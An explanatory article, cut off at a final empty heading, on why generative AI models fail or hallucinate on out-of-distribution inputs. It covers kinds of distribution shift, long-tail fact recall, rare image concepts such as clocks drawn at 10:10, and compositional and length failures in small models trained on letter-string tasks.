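# Out-of-distribution generalization in generative AI: why models fail or hallucinate on unfamiliar inputs, and what is being tried

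## What does "out of distribution" mean for a generative model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on inputs that differ from its training data. Failures to generalize predate chatbots. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's mail may misjudge the mail of someone in another line of work. Such failures are harder to spot in generative models, which produce text, images or other data instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls them silent because the model often produces a fluent wrong answer when it should have declined to answer.

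### How a generative model learns

A generative model is a fitted probability distribution. For a language model, developers cut a large body of text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this output with the token that really follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the real continuation becomes more probable. The usual loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token: close to 0 when the model was nearly certain of it, about 0.7 at a probability of one half, about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text,

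$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so a model that predicts next tokens has thereby fitted a distribution over texts. To write, the software picks a token from the output, appends it and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training on a large corpus, and it produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using worked examples of good answers and rewards for preferred or correct ones. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and outputs occur in all this data.

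Researchers have traditionally split one collection of data at random, trained a model on the larger part and tested it on the held-out remainder. This catches a model that has memorized its examples, but not one that relies on patterns peculiar to that collection. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, describes a well-known example from a task in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples tended to put a negation into the contradictory ones, so models could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. This shortcut works just as well on held-out examples, since the same people wrote them, but it may fail on a dataset that somebody else collected. In language-model benchmarks, the test distribution includes more than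 the questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also counts the prompt format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of it, so a good score under one set of conventions may not carry over to another.

### The classical kinds of shift

Statisticians write the joint distribution of an input $x$ and its correct output $y$ as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Data is out of distribution when its joint distribution differs from that of the training data. The classical names for these differences depend on which part of the distribution changed.

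Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. For example, when a translation system trained on edited prose is applied to internet posts, the spelling and slang are new to it, but the correct translation of a given sentence has not changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that language models cope with mild covariate shifts but can degrade abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to highly specialized jargon.

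Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs with a given label look the same as before. Suppose half the product reviews in a classifier's training set were complaints, and the classifier is then used on a product where only one review in twenty is a complaint. Complaints still read the same way, but because they were much more common in training, the classifier will wrongly flag some other reviews as complaints.

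With concept shift, the same input acquires a different correct answer. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for a mascara. (Hupkes and colleagues, from whom the example comes, use "label shift" for this case, so the term needs checking in each paper.)

These definitions suit a classifier. In a language model the outputs are text too, and a change in the kind of text coming in usually also changes which continuations are right. Hupkes and colleagues call this combined change full shift. They also point out that a prompt can undo a concept shift. Putting the words "review of a mascara" before the phrase makes it a different input, so its correct label no longer conflicts with the one for software. A change that would require retraining a classifier may therefore require only a different prompt for a language model.

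### Why the definition fits large models badly

The classical view assumes one training distribution and one test distribution. Wang and colleagues think this is too coarse for models trained in several stages, each with its own data. In their example, a model fails to follow a coding instruction in an unusual format because its post-training examples contained nothing similar, though pretraining may have covered plenty of similar text. The model already has the knowledge to carry out the instruction, so more knowledge would not help. Wang and colleagues therefore define an input as OOD relative to a particular stage, when its probability under that stage's data falls below some threshold. This definition is more precise, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and for many commercial models nobody outside the company has the data needed to apply it.

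New wording alone doesn't seem to put a text out of distribution. For *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for every run of tokens from 500 Reddit posts and scientific texts that people had written after the corpus was collected. Only 5% of the two-token runs were missing from the Pile, but 98% of the ten-token runs were, and the longest match was 66 tokens. If every text without an exact match in the training data counted as out of distribution, almost every prompt longer than a sentence or two would qualify. Merrill and colleagues chose these documents because they were the same kind of text as the Pile's, and they treat them as in-distribution, which seems right.

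The same index showed the opposite problem, that held-out data may not be unseen. In the Pile's official held-out set, 13.6% of documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% of the 1,000-token samples appeared there in full.

A new input is hard when it requires something the model has not learned, but a new sentence may require nothing new. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) describe a model whose training data pairs English with French and French with German, but never English with German. Translating English into German is out of distribution for this model, but it can still do so in two familiar steps if it writes out the French in between.

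### Six kinds of novelty

Since "out of distribution" covers so much, it helps to ask what exactly is unfamiliar about an input.

| Kind of novelty | What the training data lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare content | More than a few mentions of a fact, word or object (the "long tail") | The birthplace of an obscure botanist |
| New combination | This arrangement of parts, though each part is common | English to German by way of French |
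| Greater length | Problems with this much text or this many steps | A forty-step calculation after training on ten steps |
| Unfamiliar format | This wording, layout or notation for a familiar problem | A routine question with stray symbols in it |
| New task | The rule or goal itself | A newly invented board game, explained in the prompt |
| Later date | Anything from after the data was collected | Yesterday's election result |

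The kinds overlap in practice. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a doctor asks about a new drug for an unusual group of patients. The question combines a later date with rare content and perhaps an odd format. (They call several simultaneous shifts "compositional", which is different from the composition of known parts.) Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A search engine can supply yesterday's news, but a calculator is the better tool for a twenty-digit multiplication. Novelty also varies in degree within each kind. For a model trained on ten-step problems, a twelve-step problem is a smaller departure than a forty-step one.

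### Stand-ins for familiarity

Nobody can look up how probable a prompt was under a model's training distribution, so researchers use proxies. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because they use different ones.

When a training corpus is public, researchers can count how often a phrase appears in it. Infini-gram, a search index over tokenized corpora, returns the number of exact matches in about thirty milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) applies it to the corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and describes its limitations. The index misses sentences reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a different line break, because they become different sequences of tokens, so the count is a minimum. It also omits the separate data used in a short final stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. Even a count of zero needs checking, because a failed query also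 comes back empty. *OLMoTrace* (2025) starts from a model's answer and finds passages that contain parts of it word for word in more than a trillion tokens of training data. Neither method detects paraphrases, which matters for benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found test questions in web corpora, in most cases together with their answers, and warns that reworded answers could inflate scores too. Phrase counts also don't measure how often a skill appears in the training data.

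Researchers have to infer what is in a closed model's training data from what they know about open models. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlaps with its unusual images by no more than 5%. Applying this estimate to closed models assumes that their training data is similar.

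For code, researchers similarly use the number of public repositories in a programming language to estimate how much of that language is in the training data. This is why esoteric languages, which have few repositories, are used to test models on unfamiliar inputs. The estimate is rough because repositories vary enormously in size, the count leaves out manuals and tutorials, and developers may filter or reweight code before training on it.

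Testing on data from after training is the cleanest way to guard against memorized answers, provided that the developer has disclosed the true cutoff for every training stage. But newer text can still resemble the training data. For example, the Reddit posts that Merrill and colleagues used postdate the Pile but are otherwise similar to much of the text in it.

Researchers can also design new tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six new image distortions. Recent models had begun to saturate the older robustness tests, which distort ordinary photographs, and nobody could tell whether the models had become more robust or had seen the same distortions in their web-scale training data. A new test is useful for a limited time, because publishing it puts it on the web, where it can end up in later training data. Its novelty may also be assumed more than shown. Hupkes and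 colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that never check how their test data relates to the training data, often because the researchers have no access to the training data.

Full control requires training a model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does so with TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The model processes text letter by letter, which rules out confusion from the way words split into tokens, so a misspelled word in the test is almost certainly new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on an artificial language of letter strings for the same reason. These setups are less realistic. Zhao and colleagues concede that such an environment may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language, and a small model trained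 only on letter strings has far less to draw on than one trained on much of the internet.

### A bound on the damage

It is tempting to want a law by which performance falls as inputs move away from the training data. Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem as the foundation for one:

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the inequality fails. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of question-answer pairs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

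Let the loss be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that $B=1$. At a distance of 0.1, the middle term allows up to 20 extra errors in every 100 answers. At 0.5 it reaches $2\times1\times0.5=1$, so at that distance or any greater one, the theorem allows every answer to be wrong even after flawless training.

The factor of 2 in this bound is unnecessary. It appears because the proof in the paper's appendix uses an inequality for quantities between $-B$ and $B$, but the theorem assumes losses between 0 and $B$, for which $B\,\Delta$ is enough. With the tighter constant, a distance of 0.5 permits a rise of 0.5.

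Even a tighter upper limit does not predict how well a model will perform. If a translation system is trained only on sentences of up to twenty words and tested only on longer ones, the distance is 1, the maximum, whether the system translates the long sentences perfectly or not at all. Long texts also push the distance towards its maximum, because slight differences in word choice add up over thousands of words until the two sources are easy to tell apart. The claim that reasoning breaks down with distance therefore has to rest on Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because the theorem is compatible with reasoning either breaking down or holding up.

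A more serious gap is that the proof does not cover a model fitted on the same data used to compute $\hat R_{\text{train}}$. The last term of the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent losses can stray from its expected value. The proof treats the model as fixed before the examples are drawn, but training picks weights that do well on those examples. For example, a model that memorizes 10,000 training examples and answers everything else wrongly has a training loss of 0. With no shift and $\delta=0.05$, the bound implies an error rate of at most about 1.2%, but the true rate could be close to 100%. The proof would hold if $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ were the loss on fresh examples from the training distribution.

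Liang and colleagues avoid this gap by proving their bounds for every model in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. This adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the class, and for very large networks the term may be too big for the bound to be useful. Their result also covers the English-to-German case, where total variation doesn't help because the training data contains no complete example of the task, so the distance is 1. They add up the risks of the single steps instead. If a task takes ten steps, and each goes wrong 1% of the time when everything before it is correct, the final answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. (Their own bound uses a different loss and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step, not on the number of steps.) When the steps themselves are unfamiliar, the bound includes a penalty for each, equal to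 the most that the shift could change the expected loss of any model in the class. A difference between the data sources that affects no model's loss therefore adds no penalty. All of this assumes that the text at each step contains whatever the next step needs, and in their experiments keeping explicit track of that state was crucial.

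## How much worse are models on rare facts, words and images?

Language models answer questions about well-known people and places far better than questions about obscure ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how closely accuracy on trivia questions follows the number of times a fact appeared in training. For each question, they counted the documents in public training corpora that mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were Dante and Florence.

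The count of relevant documents is rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Accuracy still rose strongly with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

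### What thirty points cost

Statisticians call this kind of relation log-linear. Accuracy rises by the same amount each time the count grows by the same factor:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant documents and $b$ is the gain in accuracy when $n$ rises tenfold. For BLOOM-176B, $b$ is roughly 10 percentage points. At that rate, raising accuracy by 30 points takes $10\times10\times10=1{,}000$ times as many documents. A fact with 10 documents would need 10,000, and a fact with 1,000 would need a million. Doubling the number of documents adds only about 3 points. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

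At this rate, a web corpus five times as large with the same mix of topics would add only about 7 points. New sources don't help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts with little support in one usually had little in the others (the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97). Larger models did better on questions about rare facts, but extrapolating the trend suggested that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion. However, the extrapolation assumes models that answer immediately, and many current models reason first.

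### Are rare things also harder?

Obscure facts might be difficult for some reason other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues checked this on a second set of questions that people had also answered. People scored highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the necessary text in front of them, so their scores show that the questions were clear but not whether the facts were easy to memorize.

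Their retraining experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web corpus, sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but barely changed on the rare ones, where the first model had already done poorly. Since the questions were the same both times, their difficulty can't explain the drop. The experiment doesn't show how accuracy varies with the number of relevant documents, because the researchers removed all of them rather than, say, nine in ten.

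Another way to separate rarity from difficulty is to compare a common task with a rare one that takes the same work. McCoy, Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In one test, the models decoded shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers and is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2. Both models decoded rot-13 much better than the shift of 2.

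The comparison between shifts of 13 and 2 is imperfect. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer when the shift is 13, but not when it is 2. But the pattern also appeared in tasks without this flaw. GPT-4 did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

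McCoy and colleagues also kept the task fixed and varied the text. They took ordinary news sentences and replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
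|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, usual or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The probability of the output generally mattered more than that of the input. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

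The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text. Only one sentence fits the coded message exactly, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model that decodes the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to several candidates, and the second factor then gives more ordinary sentences an advantage. In one case, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

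In those tests, the models gave single answers to plain prompts. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its final answer. It still did better when the correct output was more probable. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

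The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far more tokens to form the unusual acronyms about as accurately as the usual ones.

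### How much of the gap remains

A wrong answer about a rare fact can mean that the model's weights don't store the fact, or that they do but the model fails to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (for instance, from Dante to Florence and from Florence to Dante). A model had to get all four right in most of its attempts.

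Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. When it had to answer immediately, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. When it could reason before answering, these figures rose to about 83% and 96%, and the gap shrank from 21.4 points to 12.5. The models were probably not working out the answers, because each fact needs only a single step. Reasoning also helped far less with facts that the models had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

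The problem has therefore shrunk a good deal for facts of this kind. But these facts come from little-read Wikipedia pages, and developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and results for 201 models released up to mid-2026. The tiers are poor evidence about frequency, because Li assigned questions to them according to which of six reference models could answer, so scores were bound to fall from tier to tier.

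His comparisons with outside measures don't have this problem. For 345 computer scientists, Li asked models to name the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Averaged over 140 models of all sizes, the recognition rates were as follows:

| Citations of the researcher's work | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 24% |
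| 1,000–4,999 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 59% |

Between 100 and 10,000 citations, recognition rose by a little over 20 points for each tenfold increase. Citations are an imperfect measure of how often a researcher is mentioned in the training data, and together with a related index they explained only about 35% of the variation between researchers. After Li controlled for citations, models recognized 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with distinctive ones. Text about other people with the same name may make a researcher harder to recognize.

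Models can identify a famous subject and still get facts about it wrong. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For those with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. People mention a famous bridge thousands of times without saying when it opened. Results also varied by field. Models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the number of Wikipedia editions would predict, and much worse on those of towns and other places. Average recognition of computer scientists was 57% for those in information retrieval and 18% for those in computer architecture, though the first figure is based on only seven people.

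Newer models of the same size were hardly any better. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of roughly 15 points, but each later month of release added only 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li dropped questions that a larger reference model missed and a smaller one answered, so the benchmark somewhat favours size. Still, the result is consistent with arbitrary facts taking up room in the weights and better training methods being unable to compress them much. Reasoning raised the models' scores by an average of 2.3 points, but didn't help in the most obscure tier. This fits with Calderon and colleagues' results, since a model can't retrieve facts it never stored.

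A larger model also gets further down the list of obscure facts in Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for whether the works existed, had correct details and suited the topic. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right)$$

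$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public index, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two variables explain about 60% of the variation. By these coefficients, making a model ten times as large raises the score as much as switching to a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. In a simpler straight-line fit, each tenfold rise in the number of works added about 0.08 to the score.

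DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

The contrast between these two topics probably exaggerates the effect of frequency. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02), which Smith and colleagues attribute to the model scoring near the maximum on most topics. When the index contains only 32 works on a subject, listing ten relevant ones is hard however well the model has learned them. The study is also correlational and in English only. Smith and colleagues point out that many languages have orders of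 magnitude less training text, so the relation could look very different in those languages, but they didn't test it.

Popularity doesn't help every model in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities into three popularity groups of 200, based on how many statements the public database Wikidata has about each one. It measured precision, the share of a model's claims that are right, and recall, the share of the expected facts that the model produces. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Both figures rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 9% in all three groups.

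Some rare facts also have more than one documented account, and a model may give only one of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about such facts. It reports that open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account for an average of 5.5% of the questions, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.4%. Accuracy scores that accept any one correct answer would not detect when a model leaves out the other accounts.

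### Rare concepts and unusual images

For images, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how models' performance on 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, varies with how often each concept appears in the training data. They counted the training examples that contained each concept in both the caption and the picture, then tested 10 models that match images to text and 24 image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. The relation was again log-linear, so each equal gain in performance required multiplying the amount of data by the same factor.

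Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained an image-matching model on the rest. A concept's frequency still predicted the model's performance, so near-copies alone don't explain the pattern. But some rare categories may be harder in themselves, for instance when two aircraft differ only in small details. The evidence is also weaker for image generators than for image matching. The main plots for generators use an automatic score of how attractive a picture is, which is a poor measure of whether it shows the right thing. However, the paper reports similar trends for human ratings and for scores of how well the image fits the prompt.

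These counts treat each concept separately, so a common object in an unusual state still counts as common. Clocks are a good test of such cases, because advertisers have photographed watches at ten past ten for decades and anyone can check the position of the hands. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators on two commercial platforms on 7 October 2026. Each image had to contain three clocks. When the prompt mentioned no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The rate was no lower in the 20 current models (69%) than in the 32 older ones (62%).

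Cazzaniga then asked the current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of the hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description plus a drawing of the clock faces | 75% | 2% |

Results varied widely between models. When the prompts gave the time in digits, three of the 20 models got all nine of their images right and eleven got none right. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly in all the tests, so the failure isn't inherent to image generators. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, in words or not at all. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that several generators' images cluster around 10:10 when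 the prompts ask for other times.

The tendency to draw 10:10 accounts for less than half of the errors. When the prompt gave the times in digits, 309 of the 540 clocks were wrong, and 136 of those showed 10:10. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, yet it produced no fully correct image from digits. Some models evidently have a separate problem converting a time into hand angles. In six images from a pilot test, the requested time appeared as text on the clock face while the hands showed 10:10.

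Cazzaniga didn't examine any training data, so the link to advertising photographs is plausible but untested. The study used only three target times. Two AI models read the clocks without knowing the prompts and agreed on 96% of them in the main study, but no person has yet checked a random sample of the readings they agreed on. It is also unclear whether other unusual combinations fail as often. Cazzaniga mentions the wine glass filled to the brim as another well-known case but didn't measure it.

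The test with the drawing is the best check on whether the unusual times are too hard to draw. Among the 18 models that accept such a drawing, providing it raised the share of fully correct images from 38% with digits to 75%, and MAI Image 2.5 went from none of its nine images to all nine. That model could evidently draw the hands in the right places but couldn't work out those places from the written prompt. Some of the gain may have come from the drawing's plain clock face, which several models copied along with the angles and which may be easier to draw. Krea 2 produced no fully correct image even with the drawing.

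## How much worse are models on unfamiliar structures?

A model can fail on new combinations, lengths and formats even when it can handle each part of the problem separately. When a model trained on the web handles an unusual combination correctly, it may have combined the parts itself, or the combination may have been in its training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers often can't tell the difference, which is why much of the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data.

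### Letter strings with two operations

Zhao and colleagues built an environment of this kind called DataAlchemy. Each problem is a short string of letters followed by labels for the operations to perform on it. There are two operations. Rotation applies the rot-13 cipher, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Doing both gives CCYRN in either order. The training examples show the string after the first operation, as a short chain of thought, and then the final answer.

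The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch and counted a response as correct only if the whole chain matched. In their main example, the score was 100% on combinations from the training data, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and 0% when the problem included an operation missing from training.

The 0% is unsurprising, because a model can't learn what a label stands for if the label never occurs in training. A person who had studied the same examples would also have to guess. The result for new combinations is more interesting, because both operations appeared in training. The table reports the intermediate string and the final answer separately.

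| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the top two rows, the model performs the first operation correctly and then gets the second one wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on rotate–shift. Asked to rotate HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again, the model correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted it, as it had in training, and answered HFCU.

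In the bottom row, the model rotates and then shifts, although the problem asks for the opposite order. Its intermediate string is wrong, but its answer is right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. To prevent right answers from wrong steps like these, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, since order matters when reversing is combined with shifting. A model trained on one order of shifting and reversing got 0% of both the steps and the answers right on the other order. When trained on three of the four possible pairs of shift and reversal, the model correctly answered about 10% of problems with the remaining pair.

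### Is it a mirage?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that models reproduce patterns from their training data without drawing logical inferences. Their experiments do show models reproducing patterns, but the training data did very little to encourage anything else.

For the model trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, every training problem that begins with a shift ends with a rotation. The model could therefore learn to always rotate after a shift, ignoring the second label on those problems, and still make no training errors. This shortcut would produce the pattern in the table, with a correct first step and a wrong second one. A model trained on a single combination could ignore both labels, because every training problem has the same two.

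The shortcut would also explain the 0.01% accuracy. A model that rotates when it should shift is right only if both operations give the same result, as with ANAN, which becomes NANA either way. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%. Zhao and colleagues also trace the occasional correct answer to this coincidence.

Still, the rule "apply each label's operation" fits the training data as well as the shortcut does, and a person would probably prefer it. The experiments therefore suggest that writing out a chain of thought isn't enough to lead a model to the general rule when a shortcut also fits the data. They can't show what happens when the training data rules out the shortcut, because two operations allow only four pairs.

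Performance on the new combination recovered quickly when roughly 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples came from it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that makes one more pattern familiar. A few counterexamples may also be enough to make the model stop using the shortcut. Distinguishing these explanations would require fine-tuning on one missing combination and testing on another, which needs a larger set of operations. A related test, with new strings and familiar operations, favours the patch explanation. Fine-tuning helped when the test strings closely resembled the added ones, but performance stayed at its lowest level when they differed by three edits.

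Goedecke makes three other objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to an early version of the paper. He argues that following a fixed sequence of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves considering several approaches and abandoning some. He also thinks that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, and that nobody should call a model's reasoning fake without comparing it with human reasoning.

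The objection about size is somewhat weaker now, because the published results include models with up to 3 billion parameters, and larger models failed in the same way. The point about computation limits what we can conclude from the experiments about open-ended problems, but it hardly excuses the models' failures, since applying two known operations in order ought to be easier. Goedecke is right that the experiments lack a human comparison. Without one, they can show that these models generalize badly, but not that the models generalize worse than people given the same examples.

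Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on their data. On new combinations, the models scored 8.52% and 0.01%. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of the same rigid kind. In normal use, someone would explain in the prompt what the labels mean. The result is a good reason to be wary of narrow fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about how these models reason without it.

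Finally, Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem in which success falls exponentially once a problem is novel enough:

$$\pi\le e^{-\kappa(\mathcal T-\tau)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a fully correct chain, $\mathcal T$ is a weighted count of the new letters, operations and combinations in the problem, $\kappa$ sets how steeply the limit falls, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The proof assumes that every new item multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. Exponential decline follows directly from that assumption, so the theorem is not independent evidence for it. The proof also rules out the positive threshold stated in the theorem. It sets $\tau=\ln\pi_0/\kappa$, where $\pi_0$ is the success rate on familiar problems. Since $\pi_0$ is at most 1, its logarithm can't be positive, so $\tau$ can't be either.

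### New lengths and formats

The same models failed when the strings changed length. A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on that length and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. When asked to rotate and shift the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of TYYDV.

The number of steps had a similar effect. The fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct solved every two-step problem, but at most 0.26% of problems with an unfamiliar number of steps (one or three). The one-step failures are striking because every two-step problem they solved includes a one-step problem.

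Again, the training data did not vary in the feature being tested. If every string has four letters, the rule "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the problem has". Performance on other lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training strings together and cut them into segments, which exposed the model to a range of lengths.

A test of unfamiliar formats added noise to the problems by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. With 5% noise, exact matches fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B-Instruct. At 30% noise, both models scored about 1% or lower. Inserting symbols reduced performance the most.

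However, much of this noise changes the problem. Deleting one of two operation labels turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, and these models couldn't solve one-step problems anyway. Replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information needed for the answer. Changes to the letters and operation labels hurt performance much more than changes to the rest of the prompt, which is consistent with altered problems causing part of the loss.

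Changes to a question that don't change its correct answer are a better test of how format affects models. Zhao and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues, as evidence that irrelevant phrases and altered symbols can considerably lower leading models' scores. The models in that study are now old, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

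### More variety in training

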